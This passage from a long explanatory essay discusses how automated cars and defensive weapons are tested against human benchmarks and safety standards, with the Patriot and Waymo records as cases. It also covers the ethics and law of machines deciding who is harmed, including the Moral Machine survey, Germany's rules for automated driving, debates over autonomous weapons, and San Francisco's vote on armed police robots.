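The average driver in these comparisons includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average does not make a car safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that average drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, sober and attentive drivers have 40, and a machine has 50. The machine halves the average driver's crashes, but a passenger who would otherwise have had a sober, attentive driver is more likely to be in a crash.

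Nobody knows how many miles people drive while fully attentive, so Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers. It instead uses a computer model of such a driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"). The model responds when events contradict what a driver expected. For example, a driver approaching a car that is waiting at a side road expects it to keep waiting. The car's first small movement gives the driver reason to doubt this, and a second later the car is plainly pulling out. Researchers mark both moments, and the model, like a person, takes longer to respond when the evidence builds up slowly. It then brakes or steers about as hard as a person would, and the simulation gives the impact speed and the risk of serious injury.

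In 2022 Waymo tried this on reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Each simulated driver took the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The attentive model avoided 62.5% of the crashes and cut the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's software avoided 75% and cut the risk by 93%. The set was small, so the difference in avoided crashes is only a few cases, and Waymo built both the software and the model. The model is still a much harder standard to beat than the average driver, because it would have prevented most of the crashes.

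Waymo also uses the attentive-driver model to test software before release. Engineers use human crash records, the company's own driving and expert judgement to collect situations in which another road user creates a sudden danger. They simulate each situation with the new software and with the model, then compare collisions and serious-injury risk across groups of similar situations. The software should do at least as well as the model.

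A test of how a system responds to sudden danger may leave out earlier decisions, such as the approach speed in Santa Monica. A developer could add a model of a careful driver who also slows down near children, but researchers would have to agree on how much.

The newest human-driven cars are another demanding comparison, because most have automatic emergency braking (AEB). Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. These cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the whole driving population and 90% fewer than the newest human-driven cars, so newer safety equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage.

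### Passing a test on a track

Regulators can also require a car to pass a fixed set of tests. The US standard for AEB, FMVSS 127, applies to cars with human drivers. Under the rule, AEB must respond to vehicles at speeds from 6.2 to 90 mph and to pedestrians at up to 45.3 mph, as SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* sets out. The track tests are more specific:

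| Test | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead is stopped, slower or braking | Avoid contact at up to 50 mph by itself, and at up to 62 mph if the driver brakes too gently |
| Adult crossing, standing or walking in the lane, in daylight and darkness | Avoid contact at up to 34–40 mph, depending on the movement |
| Child running out from behind parked cars, in daylight | Avoid contact at up to 31 mph |
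| Steel plate lying on the road | Drive over it at 50 mph without braking significantly |
| Two parked cars with a gap between them | Drive through at 50 mph without braking significantly |

The last two are the false-activation tests. A car fails them if its system adds more than 0.25 g of braking, enough to slow it by about 5.5 mph every second. A car could therefore slow noticeably and still pass. The tests also leave out several conditions that may cause phantom braking, such as dark shadows, overpasses and oncoming lorries on a bend. Testing every shadow would be impossible, but manufacturers know the two tested situations in advance and can tune their software to them.

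Under the current rule, most manufacturers must comply by 1 September 2029, and small ones a year later. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying both dates by two years. The existing dates stand unless the agency completes the change (Jacob, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*), although some reports describe the delay as settled. NHTSA says that in its preliminary tests, 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light.

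Carmakers sued over the rule in 2025, and the case is still pending. They say the standard is practically impossible to meet with available technology and would make cars brake erratically, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Safety advocates call the proposed delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

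NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. By that estimate, a two-year delay could eventually lead to about 700 more deaths, though fewer if manufacturers improve their systems anyway. The carmakers' objection would be more convincing if they published how often systems tuned to pass the 62 mph test brake unnecessarily on real roads.

### Three standards and one argument

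A car can pass every track test and still fail in a situation nobody tested. Engineering standards therefore require developers to search for hazards systematically.

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor, a failed chip or a programming error. For each hazard, engineers rate how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how hard it would be for the people involved to prevent the injury. Together, the ratings set a level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous design and testing. Sudden full braking on a motorway could rate highly on all three, partly because the driver behind may be unable to avoid the car.

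ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken. For example, a camera system may work as designed and still mistake a shadow for an obstacle. Developers who follow the standard identify the conditions that trigger such errors, reduce the risk, and keep looking for unknown dangerous situations. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. In Tempe, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions by design, so ISO 21448 fits that failure better than ISO 26262.

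Under UL 4600, the developer of an autonomous product writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard includes long lists of hazards that developers might otherwise forget, and it calls for an independent assessor. It does not set a maximum crash rate or a list of driving tests to pass.

A safety case can use the other two standards as sources of evidence. Suppose a developer claims that its car is acceptably safe near schools at drop-off time. The argument might look like this:

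| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes and computers rarely fail | Fault analysis under ISO 26262 | Failures in use that the analysis missed |
| The car recognises children in rain and low sun | Tests of difficult conditions under ISO 21448 | A child whom the sensors detect late |
| The car drives slowly enough to stop for a hidden child | Stopping-distance calculations and driving logs | Children stepping out closer than the developer assumed |
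| Remote staff do not overrule a cautious car | Records of their answers | A wrong answer that sends the car forward |

The last column lists what the developer should look for once the cars are on the road. Under UL 4600, developers have to keep monitoring for these signs and revise the argument when they find one. For example, if the argument was based on children stepping out at 8 metres and the logs show them stepping out at 5, the claim about speed has failed, even if no car has hit anyone.

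The argument can still be bad, because the company that wants to sell the car usually writes it and may look only for supporting evidence. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed important dangers. The people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

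The obvious remedy is a competent outside reviewer with access to the evidence, but US federal rules do not require one for automated cars. On 26 June 2026, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary programme to evaluate their safety, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Waymo says it has independent analysis of its safety case, but the public has to judge the company mainly by its crash record.

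### Eleven engagements

The public record of real engagements is much thinner for weapons. American Patriot units in 2003 had 2 fratricides in 11 engagements, which gives a 95% interval for the fratricide rate of 2.3% to 51.8%. Two or more fratricides in 11 engagements would have only a 2.5% chance of happening if the true rate were at the lower limit, as would two or fewer if it were at the upper limit. The calculation assumes that the engagements were independent, which is doubtful because the batteries shared software, training and faulty identification equipment.

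It would also be hard to prove that a repair works by firing missiles. By the rule of three, the Army would need about 300 engagements without a fratricide to show that the fratricide rate is below 1%. At roughly $4 million for each modern Patriot interceptor, the missiles alone would cost over a billion dollars.

Testing the decision to fire costs much less if nothing is fired. A battery can track real air traffic with its launchers disabled and record every aircraft that its software would have treated as a missile. It would need to track about 300,000 flights without an error to show an error rate below one in 100,000 flights, which would take 600 days at 500 flights a day. Several batteries in different places could finish sooner.

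Peacetime traffic is easier to handle than wartime traffic, though, because transponders mostly work and nobody is jamming the radar. Testers therefore have to create the difficult cases, for example by having pilots switch off their identification equipment and descend steeply towards a base, as the Tornado did. They should also tell the crew as little as possible, because a crew that expects a test will check more carefully than one that has seen nothing unusual for a month.

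Simulation lets engineers run tests that would be too numerous or too dangerous to run live. They can simulate thousands of mass attacks with friendly aircraft in the way, and repeat each one with a different firing threshold to see how many missiles and friendly jets the system would hit. But a simulated missile behaves as its programmers expect, and a real one may not. In 1991, Iraq's modified Scuds often broke up as they fell, which scattered debris and made the warhead swerve, and Patriot's designers had not prepared for this. Live trials with real targets are therefore needed to check the simulation, even if there are only a few.

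An enemy also changes tactics after seeing how a defence works. Past results therefore predict next month's performance less well for a weapon that faced last year's drones than for a car on familiar streets, because pedestrians do not look for weaknesses in the car's software.

### Who gets to see the results

Armed forces have good reason to keep some test results secret, because an enemy could exploit any weakness the results revealed. But secrecy also hides the error rates that airlines and allied pilots would need to judge their own risk. In early 2022 the Pentagon's testing office began issuing two editions of its annual report, a fuller one that the public could not read and a less detailed public one.

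That office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, is the main independent check on whether American weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own programmes. The services run the tests, but the office approves the test plans for major weapons and reports its own conclusions to Congress and the defence secretary.

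In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the Pentagon and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Critics in Congress said they would weaken independent oversight. The law still requires realistic testing before a major weapon enters full production, but fewer independent specialists are available to question how the services design the tests and interpret the results.

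Test results also help only if someone has the authority to require repairs. The Army sent Patriot to war in 2003 even though operational tests had already shown that it misclassified aircraft.

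## May a machine decide who is harmed in order to save a life?

A car or a weapon that passes every test will still sometimes protect one person by endangering another. The debate about cars has mostly been about which victim the software should choose, while the debate about weapons has mostly been about whether a machine may choose to kill at all.

### Cars that must hit somebody

In a forced-choice case, every available action will harm someone. The best-known example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the driving version, a car whose brakes have failed can either hit the group of people ahead or swerve into another group.

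In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) put such cases to the public on a website. Each session showed 13 accidents, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. The accidents differed in nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. More than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

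Participants most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. When either a young or an older group had to die, they spared the young roughly three-quarters of the time, a probability 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing the old. They also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly.

The project's website scores 117 countries on the strength of each preference, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists the scores for four of them:

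| Preference | USA | Mexico | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing more people | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Sparing the young | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Sparing people of higher status | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Japan's 0.00 means that its preference for sparing the larger group was the weakest of the 117, which is not the same as indifference.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) proposed basing automated decisions on the public's answers. It used 18 million of the survey's comparisons to model the preferences of 1.3 million people, so that software could predict which outcome those people would vote for. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that people's preferences are facts about what they want, and that adding them up does not show what is right. For example, the survey found a weak preference for sparing executives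 over homeless people, and few people would want a car to act on it. The participants were also volunteers with internet access, so they may not represent their countries.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that Awad has said the survey was originally meant only to describe people's preferences. He and his colleagues do not tell governments to follow the results, but they warn of a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children under a rule that gives them no priority.

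### The German rules

Germany had already chosen such a rule. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car executives, strictly prohibited choosing between victims based on age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The government adopted a plan to implement the commission's rules in August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, and in 2021 Germany added the ban on weighing personal features to its road traffic law.

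The commission had more difficulty with whether the number of people saved should matter. It refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several, and cited a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The passengers would probably have died anyway, but the court held that the state could not treat them as a mere means of saving people on the ground.

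Yet the commission also accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It reasoned that when engineers write the software, nobody knows who the victims will be, so a policy of fewer injuries is in everyone's interest, provided it lowers the risk to every road user equally. The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Its members could not agree on what a car should do when it can save only some of the people already in danger.

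The distinction is harder to maintain in practice, because software that engineers wrote years earlier may still steer the car towards a particular person standing in front of it.

### Dividing risk on an ordinary road

Critics of this debate say that real cars hardly ever have to choose whom to harm. The car would have to be unable to stop but still able to steer precisely, and its software would have to know who would die on each possible path. The German commission acknowledged that no technology could yet assess the consequences of an accident reliably enough for this. In the crashes described earlier, investigators found software that had lost track of someone, predicted the wrong path or approached too fast, but none that had chosen between known victims.

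Awad and colleagues accept that it is extremely hard to estimate how often such dilemmas occur, but think people should agree on a rule however rare the dilemmas are. They add that cars will more often have to divide up risk when harm is possible but not certain. Noah Goodall, an American transport researcher, argued in 2016 that the ethics of automated driving should mostly be about managing this kind of risk.

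A car divides risk whenever it chooses its speed, following distance or position in the lane. Suppose an empty driverless car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while another car is approaching. The table gives the number of people with serious injuries in a million such encounters, using invented figures:

| What the car does | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Driver behind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
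| Passes with 1 m to spare | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Passes with 1.5 m to spare | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Passes with 2 m to spare | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Waits for the oncoming car, then passes with 2 m | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Passing the cyclist at 1.5 metres instead of 1 metre halves the cyclist's risk and doubles the oncoming driver's, and four fewer people get hurt. Moving out to 2 metres lowers the cyclist's risk slightly further, but adds twice as much risk for the driver as it removes for the cyclist. If the car has to pass immediately, an engineer who wants the fewest injuries would choose 1.5 metres, while one who wants to protect whoever is in most danger would choose 2 metres, because the highest individual risk falls from 5 to 4. Waiting to pass lowers total injuries to 5 and keeps the highest individual risk at 4, but it takes a few seconds and creates a small risk for the driver behind.

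None of these changes lowers everyone's risk, so the German commission's condition, read strictly, would rule out even the move from 1 metre to 1.5 metres. The move looks fairer over many journeys, because the same person may be the cyclist on one day and the oncoming driver on another. It lowers the cyclist's risk by 5 and raises the driver's by 1, so it benefits anyone who is the cyclist in more than one in six of these encounters. Someone who never cycles still loses, but one can reasonably reply that cars create most of the danger on this road, so it is fair for their occupants to bear a little more of it.

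Legislators have already settled part of the question by setting minimum distances for passing cyclists. German traffic rules require 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres outside them, and California requires at least 3 feet (0.9 metres).

The German ban on using personal features covers only unavoidable accidents, so it does not stop a car from slowing down near children. The software would use their age to predict who might run into the road, and slowing down also protects any adults there. A car might also pass closer to cyclists wearing helmets because they are more likely to survive a crash. That would be much harder to defend, since it would put cyclists in extra danger for having been careful.

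### When force is lawful

Most legal systems allow force in self-defence when the threat is imminent, nothing milder would work, and the force is proportionate to the threat. The same conditions generally apply to defending someone else. The person harmed in self-defence is normally the attacker, but someone hit by a swerving car has usually done nothing to cause the danger. Self-defence law does not create a right to kill a bystander, so a carmaker could not justify a swerve into one as defence of its passenger.

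The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) apply these ideas to the police. Officers must try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and normally give a clear warning before they shoot. They may intentionally kill only "when strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". According to the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*, many of the key norms in the *Basic Principles* are widely regarded as binding international law. The law of armed conflict gives soldiers more freedom to attack enemy fighters.

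These questions arise mainly with robots that may fire at people. They rarely arise with a battery that shoots down missiles or uncrewed drones, because no person is the target and people are harmed only by a mistake or falling wreckage.

### A machine with no life to lose

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A soldier who sees someone raise what might be a rifle may die if he waits to make sure, but a robot can wait because an army can replace it. Arkin adds that robots feel no fear or anger, and that people under stress tend to see what they expect, which he thinks contributed to the USS Vincennes crew shooting down the airliner.

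Arkin also cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. He claims only that future robots might behave better than soldiers, not that existing ones would.

The argument about self-preservation depends on whose life is at stake. Suppose that killing an innocent person counts as the loss of one life, that losing a robot counts as a hundredth of a life, and that a real attacker would kill everyone at risk. The cost-weighted threshold used earlier for braking then gives:

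| Who is at risk if nobody fires | Fire when the chance of a real attack exceeds |
|---|---|
| The robot alone | 99% |
| One soldier | 50% |
| Ten people whom the robot is guarding | 9% |

A robot on its own can wait much longer than a soldier before firing, because it has no life of its own to protect. But by this calculation, a robot guarding ten people has reason to fire sooner than a soldier protecting only himself, because waiting would put those people at risk.

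When suspicion is low, the law can forbid a shooting that the formula favours. An officer who killed someone on a 9% suspicion could hardly call it strictly unavoidable, however many people were nearby. A guard robot held to the police standard would have to hold fire in such cases, and some of the people it guards might die as a result.

The Patriot crew that shot down a Tornado in 2003 thought it was a missile coming at them, so they had reason to fire early to protect themselves. An uncrewed battery could have waited, risking only its equipment. But the battery was there to protect nearby troops from ballistic missiles, and losing its radar would have left them exposed.

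Part of Arkin's argument still holds for a machine that protects others. It can move closer for a better look or place itself between an attacker and the people at risk, so it may not need to shoot. It also doesn't panic, but it can still fire too readily if its designers set the firing threshold too low or, as with Patriot, define a threat too broadly.

### Judgement, dignity and accountability

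Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, replies that a robot's patience is no use if it can't tell who is a civilian. He argues that nobody can define "civilian" precisely enough for a computer to apply the definition, and that deciding whether civilian deaths would be excessive depends on human judgement about the situation. A man running towards a checkpoint may be attacking it or fleeing to it, and waiting does not always show which. Human Rights Watch makes a similar point about policing, where a machine would also have to judge how much force is appropriate.

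This is partly a prediction about technology and could be wrong. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, makes an argument that would still apply if sensors improved. He holds that the law requires a human being to consider the particular case before anyone is killed, much as a defendant is entitled to a judge who could decide either way. In his view, a government that left this decision to a machine would be killing arbitrarily, even if the machine made fewer mistakes.

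Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* that robots should not have the power of life and death over people. He said machines "lack morality and mortality", a line quoted by Stop Killer Robots (2013), which campaigns for a ban. He also doubted that anyone could devise an adequate system of legal accountability for them.

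The appeal to dignity is hard to test. An artillery shell does not understand the value of a life either, and a family might not mind how a robot reached the decision to spare their house. Defenders can answer that a person chose where to aim the shell. But commanders also choose where and when to switch on an autonomous weapon, so the disagreement is about how specific a human decision has to be. Amanda Sharkey, another critic of these weapons, has advised campaigners not to rely on dignity alone.

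Asaro and Heyns mainly objected to weapons that select people as targets. Their objections are much weaker against a gun that fires only at incoming missiles, though Heyns's worry about accountability still applies if the gun hits an airliner.

### San Francisco's armed robots

In 2022 San Francisco had to decide whether its police could kill with a robot, because a new state law required police forces to get approval for certain equipment, including robots. Mission Local (2022) reports that Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's governing board, first suggested banning the use of robots as force against any person. The police replaced his proposed ban with a rule that let them use robots for deadly force only when the risk to life was imminent and outweighed "any other force option".

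On 29 November the board approved the policy by 8 votes to 3. In *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), the police said that officers would operate the robots remotely and that the robots would carry explosive charges, not guns. Only three senior officers could authorise potentially deadly use. Police in Dallas had already used a bomb-disposal robot in 2016 to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead.

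After protests, the board reversed itself a week later. It temporarily banned deadly robots and sent the question back to a committee, according to Associated Press' *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022). Across the bay, Oakland's police had wanted robots with shotguns but settled for pepper spray after public opposition.

The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* (2023), which took effect in January 2023, states that "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." According to the department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026), officers used small throwable robots seven times in 2025 to locate suspects, and used the other ground robots only in training. The department's draft *Department General Order 10.12* (2026) would prohibit using drones for any kind of force.

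Most of the philosophers' objections did not apply to this plan, because a person would have made every decision to kill. State law did not forbid it either. The city still rejected the plan, partly because opponents feared that police would become more militarised. However, one week of protest and a reversed vote are weak evidence of what most residents thought.

Arkin's point about self-preservation also applies to remote control. An officer operating a robot from behind a wall is not in danger, so he can't plead self-defence and must show that someone else is in danger. He may also have time to negotiate. Using a robot can therefore make a killing harder to justify, although it protects the officer. The police could reply that a gunman who is still shooting at hostages leaves no time to negotiate, and that officers sent in instead of the robot might be killed.

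### Permissible, excusable, and who answers

People often confuse three questions: whether an act was permissible, whether someone who wrongly thought it was has a good excuse, and who must answer for the harm. A European court case shows how far the answers can differ. In Gibraltar in 1988, British soldiers shot dead three IRA members who they believed were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. The three were unarmed, and there was no bomb in the car.

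In fact, then, the soldiers did not need to shoot. In *McCann and Others v. The United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights did not fault them, because they had honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to fire. But by 10 votes to 9 it held the United Kingdom responsible for how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar and had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

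Excuses of this kind don't easily apply to machines. Courts make allowances for a person who has to decide in a second under threat of death, but software cannot be frightened, and the engineers who set its rules had months to think about them. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving notes that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law but may not be culpable. It doubts that such a judgement, made afterwards about one person's situation, can be turned into a general rule for cars.

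The commission concluded that responsibility shifts from the driver to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that make the rules. After the Tempe crash, however, responsibility stayed mostly with the person in the car. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had little excuse for watching a television show, but Uber's engineers had much more time than she did to consider that people cross roads away from crosswalks.

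Sometimes nobody may be to blame. The commission compares collision avoidance to an airbag that inflates when it shouldn't and kills someone. The death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything it reasonably could to reduce the risk. That leaves the victim's family with no one to hold responsible, which was one of Heyns's worries about weapons. For cars, the law can compensate victims without first deciding who was to blame. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

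Under the UN's principles for the police, senior officers are responsible if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were using force unlawfully and did not do everything in their power to stop it. A similar rule for automated weapons could cover commanders who send a system to war after tests have shown that it mistakes aircraft for missiles.
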